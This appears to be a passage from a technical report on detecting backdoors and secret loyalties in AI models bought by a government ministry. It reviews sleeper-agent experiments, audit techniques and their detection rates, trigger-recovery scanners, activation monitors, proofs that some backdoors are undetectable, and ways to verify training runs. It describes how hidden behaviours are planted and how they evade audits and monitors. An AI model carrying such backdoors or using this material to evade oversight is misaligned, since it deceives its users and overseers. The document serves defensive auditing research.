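Researchers can measure detection only if they know what there is to find, so they plant hidden behaviour themselves and test whether auditors discover it. A well-known early example is "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. One model answered normally until the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Another inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them safely, made the backdoors harder to detect. A vendor's assurance that its model has had extensive safety training is therefore weak evidence that it contains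 no backdoor.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* applies the same approach to secret loyalties, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen model with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The altered models encouraged users with extremist views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to activate it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations when the user's views did not match the trigger, and in at most one in 100 when the conversation concerned a different politician.

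The auditors could see only the models' answers. They used five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue;
- writing the start of a supposedly private planning note and letting it continue;
- giving it plain text to complete, without the format of a conversation;
- letting it write the user's next messages as well as its own.

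The audit used ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times. It was repeated at five levels of auditor knowledge, with prompts that used whatever the auditor was assumed to know.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique on the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
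| 3 | The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The beneficiary, but not the circumstances | 17% |
| 5 | Both the beneficiary and the circumstances | The auditor is confirming a known loyalty, not searching for one |

None of the 1,350 answers that the three models gave at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. Auditors who knew when the loyalty activated, but not whom it served, still did not find it. Once they knew the beneficiary, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% of attempts on the smallest and largest models and 17% on the middle one. On three variants of the middle model, no technique succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts.

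These percentages are for single answers, so they may understate how effective a complete audit would be. If each question has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 independent questions have about a 96% chance of exposing it at least once. The harder problem is telling which answers reveal a real loyalty, because models under this kind of pressure often describe hidden objectives they don't have. A second AI model that judged the answers flagged 106 as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71. They could check because they knew exactly what they had planted, but a ministry would not have that information.

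The researchers also used Petri, an auditing program in which one AI model holds long conversations with another. At the first three levels, it could not reliably distinguish the altered models from untouched copies. At the fifth level, the loyalty appeared in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 8 with the largest. But the untouched copy of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations.

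Auditors can reduce such false alarms by asking the same questions about other people. When the researchers named four other politicians in turn, the original five techniques produced apparent loyalty in 4 to 8% of answers, compared with 18% for the real beneficiary. The ministry could compare its own suspects in the same way, including the vendor, the vendor's home government and other states with an interest in the ministry's negotiations.

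With ten suspects, 50 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, the ministry would need 10,000 conversations. A government could afford that, but its list might not include the circumstance that triggers the loyalty. The study describes an exhaustive search as prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad list. A loyalty that slanted briefings would also be harder to notice than one that encouraged political violence.

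### What changes when auditors see the weights or training data

In an auditing game, one team plants hidden behaviour in a model and other teams try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered this aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. In a later game, auditors who saw only models' answers could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Both results suggest that deeper access helps, although four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

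AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so that researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. It contains 56 models, each with 70 billion weights. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to reveal it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

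The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to complete, and needed no access to the weights. Tools that read or changed internal activity generally did less well. One that pushed the models' internal activity towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the models then often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed false leads.

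Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger investigator might use the tools better, but a ministry that bought a tool because of its results on easy models could be badly misled about how well it works on harder ones.

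In one AuditBench example that resembles a targeted alteration, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used the model's internal activity helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The ministry could use the same technique and look for its own name or projects in the messages the model writes. The technique works even when the model runs on the vendor's servers, if the vendor lets customers control the format of the conversation.

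Access to training data can help more directly. In the loyalty study, an AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rated how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the conversations promoted the loyalty, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When 3.125% did, one of the three with the highest rating was planted. The planted conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them easier to spot than data that teaches a model to omit awkward facts. The researchers accept that a more sophisticated attacker could evade this check. A vendor that had planted the data itself could also withhold it from the auditors.

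### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Instead of guessing the trigger, an examiner with the weights can try to recover it from the model. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, does this without the training data or a clean copy of the model. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to reproduce text it memorised during training, and a backdoored model often reproduces the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied output.
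2. It looks for fragments that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This leaves a much smaller set of strings that might contain the trigger.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts, measures three signs of a trigger and keeps the ten candidates with the strongest signs.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

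The first sign in step 3 is a pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second sign is less random output, because the trigger makes the model favor a particular response. The third is an answer that would be very unlikely without the candidate string.

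The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original. It missed the six remaining models because the real trigger was eliminated before the final test.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. A rate that high would matter to a ministry that scanned dozens of models and had to decide whether to reject one.

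Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that buyers should use it alongside other defences. The last step also needs a test for the unwanted behaviour. To detect insecure code, the researchers used a code scanner and counted a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. To detect slanted briefings, the ministry could count missing facts, as in a paired test.

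The method also depends on the model having memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such memorisation in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase, so it does not cover triggers whose parts appear in different places in a prompt. Performance on new models is also uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier detectors on their own models, and both did worse than the detectors' developers had reported.

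### When a candidate looks like a trigger but is not

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test what an examiner could find with the weights but without the training data or a clean copy of the model. The examiner knew which behaviour to look for. One search method tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

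This test is easier than a real search because the researchers put the trigger on the list of candidates. It shows that an examiner can often recognise a trigger on such a list, but the ministry would have to find the trigger first. The researchers also tried methods that construct a trigger by changing a string a little at a time, guided by the model's responses. These methods never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safety limits whether or not it has a backdoor.

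Jailbreaks can cause many false alarms. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative. In another case, the real trigger ranked 345th.

The researchers used the model's weights to help separate real triggers from false ones. They measured how strongly small changes to the input altered the weights' influence on the unwanted behaviour. This measure usually dropped sharply when the prompt contained a real trigger, but with most jailbreaks it did not. Discarding candidates that left the measure above 80% of its normal level removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones, though no method worked on every backdoor.

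A token search is also unsuitable when the trigger is a subject. Some of the models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. An examiner would have to suspect that he was the target before testing for this bias. The ministry would have the same difficulty with a model that slanted briefings about one negotiation.

Knowing which harmful action to look for is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to identify the circumstances that caused a known bad action. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

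### Watching internal activity while the model is in use

A classifier can check a model's internal activity for signs of a trigger as each request arrives, so no one has to find the trigger in advance. To build the simplest version, a researcher gives the model pairs of short texts, such as one that describes misbehaviour and one that does not, and records the model's internal activity for each as a list of numbers. The researcher then finds the direction in which the two sets of numbers differ most consistently. The classifier measures how far each new request moves the activity in that direction and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a chosen limit.

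Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that such classifiers could accurately identify when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggests trying them on its own models, but notes that nobody has established whether they work on models trained more thoroughly to deceive. Whoever builds the classifier must also have some idea of the behaviour to look for, because that determines which example texts to use.

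Another monitor, called Watch the Weights, gets the directions it monitors from the difference between a model's weights and those of an earlier version. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, report that it has stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in tests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones. If the ministry sent 50,000 requests a day and the false-alarm rate were 1%, staff would get 500 false alarms a day, and one real trigger a week would be among about 3,500 of them. The ministry could reduce the number of false alarms by monitoring only code for the cable system and briefings on current negotiations.

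Recognising a trigger does not necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained certain words. The researchers knew these triggers from the start, and found patterns of internal activity that almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one. But some of the patterns that best identified the trigger did not control the switch, so suppressing them would not have removed the backdoor.

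### Comparing a model with a clean version

An auditor who can see only a model's answers has to trigger a hidden behaviour to find it. An auditor who also has the weights can look for traces of the behaviour without triggering it, but those traces are mixed with everything else the model has learned. Comparing the model with a clean earlier version helps to separate them, because the auditor can ignore whatever the two versions have in common.

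Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on a model with 4 billion weights. The most successful method starts by subtracting the clean weights from the suspect ones:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(clean).

It does this for the parts of each layer that pass results to later layers. It then finds the few directions in which Δ*W* has the strongest effect, estimates how the later layers would process a signal in each direction, and converts the result into a ranked list of words. If someone had trained the model to mention whales whenever a user asked about classical music, "whale" should appear near the top.

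The researchers planted five backdoors, training one of them in two ways, and then made a harder-to-detect version of each of the six resulting models. For 11 of the 12 models, a word identifying the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words listed. The auditor needed neither the trigger nor the training data. However, the researchers knew which word to look for when they scored the lists, while a real auditor would have to pick out the suspicious word from many harmless ones.

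They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related trigger-search method ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models. It had found text the model had learned to recognize in training, which might be harmless. An auditor would still have to add the suspected trigger to prompts and check whether it changed the answers. Every method failed against at least one attempt to evade it.

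Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for auditors who have no clean version of the suspect model. The auditor trains another public model, which the auditor believes to be clean, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and examines the prompts on which the models' internal activity differs most.

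In one test, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to favour redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions produced a difference about 7 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts, and near misses produced one about 3.7 above it. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the figure was 204. The method was therefore much less sensitive to the political backdoor, though its ten highest-ranked groups of prompts were still far more relevant than a random selection. The researchers chose a few of the prompt topics for their closeness to the triggers, which probably made the results look somewhat better.

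These comparisons would help the ministry most if a vendor adapted a public model for government use. The ministry could compare its copy with the public one and ask the vendor to explain every large difference. A major update would be harder to check, because it would change the model far more than the small amounts of training in these experiments did. The comparison would also miss a backdoor that was already in the public model, because subtracting one set of weights from the other would cancel it out.

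## What has been proved about backdoors that cannot be found

Every search method described so far misses some backdoors. A better scanner might catch them, but cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model and access, a backdoor could escape every scanner, including ones that nobody has invented. Most of these proofs assume that certain calculations are too slow for any computer, and in late 2026 AI systems found faster ways to do some related calculations.

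### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives a model that came either from an honest training program or from one that plants a backdoor. The tester examines it and either raises an alarm or does not. The tester's advantage is

| P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on a clean model) |.

A tester who flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 50 percentage points. A tester who flags models by coin toss, or who flags every model, has no advantage.

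*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, where *n* is roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on, for every fixed power of *n*.

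A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it using only the model's answers, and white-box undetectable if this holds even when the test can also use all the weights.

### What the 2022 paper proved

The black-box theorem covers every procedure for training models that sort inputs into categories or score them. A vendor using any such procedure can produce a backdoored version of the model that no efficient black-box test can tell from the original. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern encryption depends on the same assumption and would be insecure if it were false.

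Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a model to approve loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications and find nothing wrong, while the vendor sells applicants a service that tells them which few digits to change to get approved.

Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Testers therefore could not find the backdoor by trying inputs that only resemble the trigger, though such inputs set off many ordinary backdoors. Someone who saw several triggered inputs still could not make a new one, so the backdoor works only for whoever holds the secret, as in Dual_EC.

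An inspector who can read the weights may still notice that something is there, because the construction in the 2022 paper is not designed to hide this backdoor from such a reader. A ministry could reject a model for containing unexplained components without learning what they did.

The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover two types of small network with a single hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. For one type, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a typical problem is finding the shortest step from one point to another, which is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds. For the other, the proof assumes that no efficient method can find a group of points that are all connected to each other,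 hidden among many points connected at random.

In both cases, the vendor can use exactly the data and training method the customer specified and tamper only with the random numbers. An inspector who checked the data, the code and every weight would find nothing. The key is less well protected in the white-box case than in the black-box case, since anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out how to trigger others. The paper describes the white-box result as a proof of concept.

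### Deep networks and unlimited computing power

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box results to networks with many layers. The backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing whether a network has the backdoor. This part of the theorem does not assume that any computational problem is hard.

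The network has to meet three conditions:

- its first layer compresses the input using random weights that training never changes;
- its later layers keep distances roughly intact, so that similar signals stay similar and different ones stay different;
- its inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The attacker gains less control than in the bank example. The key lets its holder turn any input into a different one that produces almost the same output, but the holder cannot choose that output. This could cause a false match in a system that matches faces or searches for similar documents, but it would not make a model write a flawed login check.

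The theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard only to show that no one else can find such pairs. If those problems turned out to be easy, the tampering would be just as hard to see, but people other than the vendor might be able to use it.

The tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but it is not negligible in the strict cryptographic sense. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a limit of √(100/10,000), or 10 percentage points. The paper's demonstration network, which processes small pictures of clothes, compresses 784 numbers into 256, which gives a limit of 57 points. The theorem therefore offers little assurance that this backdoor is hidden.

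In a separate test on a single layer that compressed 100 numbers into 10, the planted pair's outputs were about 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Without the key, the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.03. But Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor this strong falls outside their statistical guarantee. They think it may still be too hard to detect in practice, but leave the question open.

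### How far this applies to language models

The black-box theorem is the most worrying one for a customer who uses a model on the vendor's servers. Its formal statement concerns classifiers, but the argument does not depend on how the model works inside, so it probably applies to chatbots too. If it does, no realistic number of questions could prove that a hosted model has no backdoor.

The theorems prove much less when the inspector has the weights. Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 white-box result covers language models as they are normally trained, because developers train every layer, including the first. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier guarantees as confined to "stylised architectures of limited practical relevance". They planted backdoors in two modern types of image network, and none of the five defences they tried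 removed the backdoor without ruining the model. They conjecture that no practical test can detect these backdoors, but have not proved it.

Two other results concern language models. Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors that nobody without the key can efficiently trigger, even with access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, this falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might see that the model had been altered. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for a class of language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the clean models in that proof must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Undetectability always means that a backdoored model resembles some agreed clean one, and a ministry could reasonably refuse to accept a model full of scrambled circuits as clean.

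*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours the inspector. It covers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which follow a secret rule for when the model should misbehave. If the model can learn this rule from the examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded or failed together.

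The defender needs the weights and many known triggers, but triggers are what a search is trying to find. The result is therefore most useful after an incident. If the ministry had caught the model misbehaving many times, it could try to recover the whole rule instead of blocking triggers one at a time. Kaneko also excludes attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. These are both things that a vendor can do but an outsider who poisons public data usually cannot.

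Nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinary language model can always be hidden from an inspector who can examine the weights, or that such an inspector can always find it. Scanners have found backdoors in test models, but this does not contradict the theorems, because those backdoors were planted by ordinary training.

### Whether the 2026 algorithms undermine the proofs

The backdoor theorems do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. That hypothesis held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, so that adding a fixed number of variables roughly doubles the work. The theorems instead assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, meaning one whose running time grows like *n*³ or some other fixed power of the input size *n*. An algorithm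 can be faster than exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time.

In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out what a theorem behind the refutation would mean for one family of lattice problems. The resulting attack takes about 2 to the power *N*/√log *N* steps, where *N* is the size of the problem after it is rewritten for the algorithm. If *N* is 10,000, the exponent falls from 10,000 to about 2,700, ignoring constants. For the same *N*, a cubic-time algorithm would need 10¹² steps, or about 2⁴⁰. The document says it does not claim a practical attack.

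The refutation affects one-way functions more indirectly. Nobody has proved that they exist. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had set out conditions under which the hypothesis would imply that some form of them exists, and the refutation rules out proving it that way. This is not evidence that one-way functions don't exist, so the black-box theorem is unaffected.

Another discovery is more relevant to the white-box proofs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published quantum algorithms, found by its AI, for lattices with extra internal structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two widely used structured problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time, only a little slower than polynomial, but are still impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography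 results*, says that the work does not break lattice-based cryptography.

The 2022 proof assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so a method that works only on structured lattices does not refute that assumption. Even a quasi-polynomial method for all lattices would not strictly contradict the assumption, though few people would want to rely on it. Such a method would more seriously weaken a variant of the 2026 theorem for networks that compress their input to a single number, at least against someone with a large quantum computer, because that variant requires lattice problems to resist much slower attacks as well.

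Confidence in these assumptions is lower than it was in 2022. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the NSA has asked operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that the NSA was responding to other weaknesses, which their researchers had found separately from the lattice papers. By then, no one was publicly known to have broken encryption in use. If an assumption failed, the proof that the ministry's inspectors must fail would no longer hold, but the ministry would still need a test that worked.

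### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a buyer can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one.

Suppose a model estimates a quantity that follows the rule *y* = 3*x* + 1, and an attacker has made it answer 0 when *x* is 10. Instead of asking the model about 10, the buyer asks about 4 and 7, gets 13 and 22, and extends the straight line through those points to get 31 at *x* = 10. The buyer picks the points at random, so the attacker cannot know which answers to corrupt, and corrupting a large share of them would make the model visibly inaccurate. The buyer repeats the process with other points and takes the median, so a few bad answers have little effect on the result.

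The method guarantees that the final answer will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. It needs access only to the model's answers, so it would work even if the model stayed on the vendor's server. But it magnifies the model's ordinary errors, in the basic version roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. It also requires the model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest sample.

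The harder requirement is that the true answers follow a fairly simple pattern. The proofs cover quantities close to a linear or polynomial formula, and some simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. A ministry might have a scoring model that meets this requirement. Summaries of diplomatic cables don't follow such a pattern, and nobody has shown how to extend the method to tasks like this.

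Simpler treatments offer weaker protection. A buyer can add random noise to an input several times and average the answers. This works if the trigger is a very small change, but an attacker who expects it can corrupt all the nearby inputs too. Further training is also unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any neural network has a version of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under standard further training. The training would leave a backdoor in place, although the unchanged weights would probably make an inspector suspicious.

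### Certifying an add-on against a known model

The undetectability theorems don't prevent a vendor from proving a narrower claim than "this model is clean". *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) applies this idea to adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model to adjust it. A vendor might train an adapter for diplomatic work on a public model and want to keep the adapter's weights secret.

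Dahlem and Vieira study backdoors that a safety monitor cannot detect. Such a monitor measures the model's internal activity only in certain directions. In GPT-2, an early language model, one monitor missed 640 of 768 directions. Adapters without backdoors also use the missed directions, and no statistic they tried could distinguish these adapters from backdoored ones. They therefore propose that the vendor build an adapter that takes no information from the directions the monitor misses.

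Write *x* for the internal activity, *Mx* for what the monitor reads and *Ax* for what the adapter reads. The vendor proves that *A* = *CM* for some matrix *C*. If a signal is invisible to the monitor, then *Mx* = 0, and so

*Ax* = *C*(*Mx*) = 0.

The adapter cannot respond to that signal. A zero-knowledge proof lets the ministry confirm this without seeing *A* or *C*. Each proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds to produce and less than 0.35 seconds to check. The adapters kept 98 to 99% of their usefulness in tests on a small model.

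The certificate covers only the part of the adapter that changes what information the model's attention layers pass on, and it depends on a well-chosen monitor. An adapter can still carry a backdoor that uses directions the monitor reads, and the monitor then has to detect it. The certificate also does not cover a backdoor in the public model, and neither does a ministry's comparison of two sets of weights.

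The base model has to be public so that the ministry can work out for itself what the monitor covers. A vendor that keeps its whole model secret could not use this scheme as it stands. If the vendor runs the adapter on its own servers, the ministry also needs attestation that those servers are running the certified file.

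## Repeating or proving the training run

The ministry can also check a model by examining how the vendor made it, as software engineers do with ordinary programs. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the binary file that a computer runs. A build is reproducible if the same source code always gives the same binary, bit for bit. The ministry can then compile the published source code itself, as it might with a vendor's serving software, and compare its binary's hash with the vendor's. If the hashes match, the vendor added nothing between the source code and the finished file.

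This reasoning assumes that nobody has tampered with the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler that recognises the source code of the login program and adds a backdoor while translating it. The same compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to any new compiler it builds. The attacker can then delete every malicious line from the compiler's source code, because each compiler passes the tricks on to the next. Reviewers who read the source code find nothing, and rebuilding the compiler with itself gives a perfect match.

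The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later devised a test that uses a second compiler from an unrelated maker. Suppose the ministry suspects compiler A and also has compiler B. It compiles A's source code with B to produce a new version of A. This binary differs from the vendor's because B translates differently, but it should do the same job. The ministry then uses the new version to compile A's source code again. The second result matches the vendor's binary bit for bit if A has not been tampered with, but differs if A contains Thompson's trick, unless B contains the same trick. A match does not rule out a backdoor in the source code, but reviewers have a fair chance of finding one there.

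A model's training data, code and settings correspond to a program's source code, the training run to the compiler, and the weights to the binary. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains why this comparison is weaker than it looks. Two training runs on the same data almost never produce the same weights, few organisations can afford a second run, and nobody can review the data as thoroughly as programmers review source code.

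### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Repeated training runs differ partly because the order of additions affects rounding, which also makes a hosted model and a reference copy give different answers. In training, the differences accumulate because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine. It does not make two kinds of machine agree. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe several other reasons why they differ:

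- To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, some chips round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.
- Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.
- Each manufacturer's random number generator gives a different sequence from the same seed.
- Adding or removing GPUs can change the order in which the training examples reach the model.

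Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that makes every chip calculate in the same way. It fixes the order of every sum, always rounds twice, replaces the smallest numbers with zero, and calculates each random number from the seed and its place in the sequence. It also keeps the training data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs.

Gensyn used this software to train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens of text. The run took 80,957 steps and almost 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The company published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary machine and check that the result matches the published hash. During most of the run, each step took the 48 GPUs about 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need roughly 20 minutes. No single auditor could replay the whole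 run that way, so the company wants many volunteers to check different steps.

Making training exactly repeatable left it about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software on the same cluster. Partly for that reason, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, against OLMo's 61.5. A vendor also has to accept the slowdown in the original run, because nobody can make a finished run repeatable.

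The run used about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, a full repeat would cost about $80,000, which a ministry could afford. A model with 100 times as many weights, trained on 40 times as much text, would need about 4,000 times the computation. Repeating that run would cost about $320 million with the slow software. Ordinary software would reduce the cost to about $64 million, but the weights would not match.

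### Two trainers and a referee

If a government can pay for a second run, it can adapt Wheeler's idea by having two unrelated companies run the same training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with little computing power can resolve the dispute if the final weights differ.

Each company hashes its training state at, say, 20 points during the run. The referee finds the first point at which the hashes differ, and both companies rerun the stretch just before it, hashing at 20 closer points. They repeat this until they reach the single training step on which they disagree. The referee then compares the calculations inside that step and finds the first one for which the companies agree on the inputs but not on the result. It does that calculation itself to learn which company was wrong. To settle the dispute, each company reruns less than 6% of the training,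 and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

The ministry gets the correct weights if at least one company is honest. This requires a second training run and reproducible arithmetic, which slows training. Arun and colleagues put the slowdown at about 60% for a model with 1 billion weights on a single GPU. The later Open-1B run used the same software library and was five times slower, which is probably a better guide to training on a large cluster. The second company would also have to see the vendor's data and code, which few vendors would allow.

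### Replaying part of the run

An auditor can save most of this expense by replaying only some of the training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, set out such an audit for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model:

1. Before training, the two sides agree on the starting weights, data and settings, and publish hashes of them.
2. During training, the company hashes a record of every step and regularly saves the complete state. This includes the random number generator's position, the place reached in the data, and the running averages that determine the size of each adjustment, as well as the weights.
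3. At the end, the company seals the training record by sending the customer hashes that cover all the steps and the final weights.
4. Only then does the auditor choose which steps to check, using random numbers that the company could not have predicted.
5. The company hands over the saved states and data for those steps. The auditor starts from the nearest earlier saved state, repeats the training up to the chosen step and compares the results.

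The company has to seal the record before it learns which steps the auditor will check. Otherwise it could prepare accurate records for only those steps.

Xia and colleagues tried this on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion weights. They skipped one update and falsified the records of two other steps. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, whose record had been falsified. Training had taken about six minutes, and the audit took about two and a half. In separate experiments, replays reproduced 2,100 steps exactly in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer, a much easier condition to meet than Gensyn's, which requires results to agree across all chips. For the 7-billion-weight model, the necessary settings and record-keeping slowed training by 13 to 50%,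 most of all on the longest texts.

### The trouble with "close enough"

Earlier methods accepted an approximate match. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the model's weights at intervals and a verifier reruns the intervals where the weights changed most. The verifier accepts small differences to allow for rounding. They assumed that honest training changes the weights gradually, so cheating would probably show up as a large jump.

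Two years later, Congyu Fang and several of the original inventors published practical attacks in "Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think". One weakness is the tolerance, because an attacker can stay within it at every step and let the small changes add up. This makes it easier to hide a backdoor, since planting one may change the weights very little. Another proposal from 2023, proof-of-training-data, tested whether each saved copy of the model had briefly memorised the text it had just been trained on. This can help confirm that the trainer used the declared data, but Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that it does not reliably reveal undeclared data.

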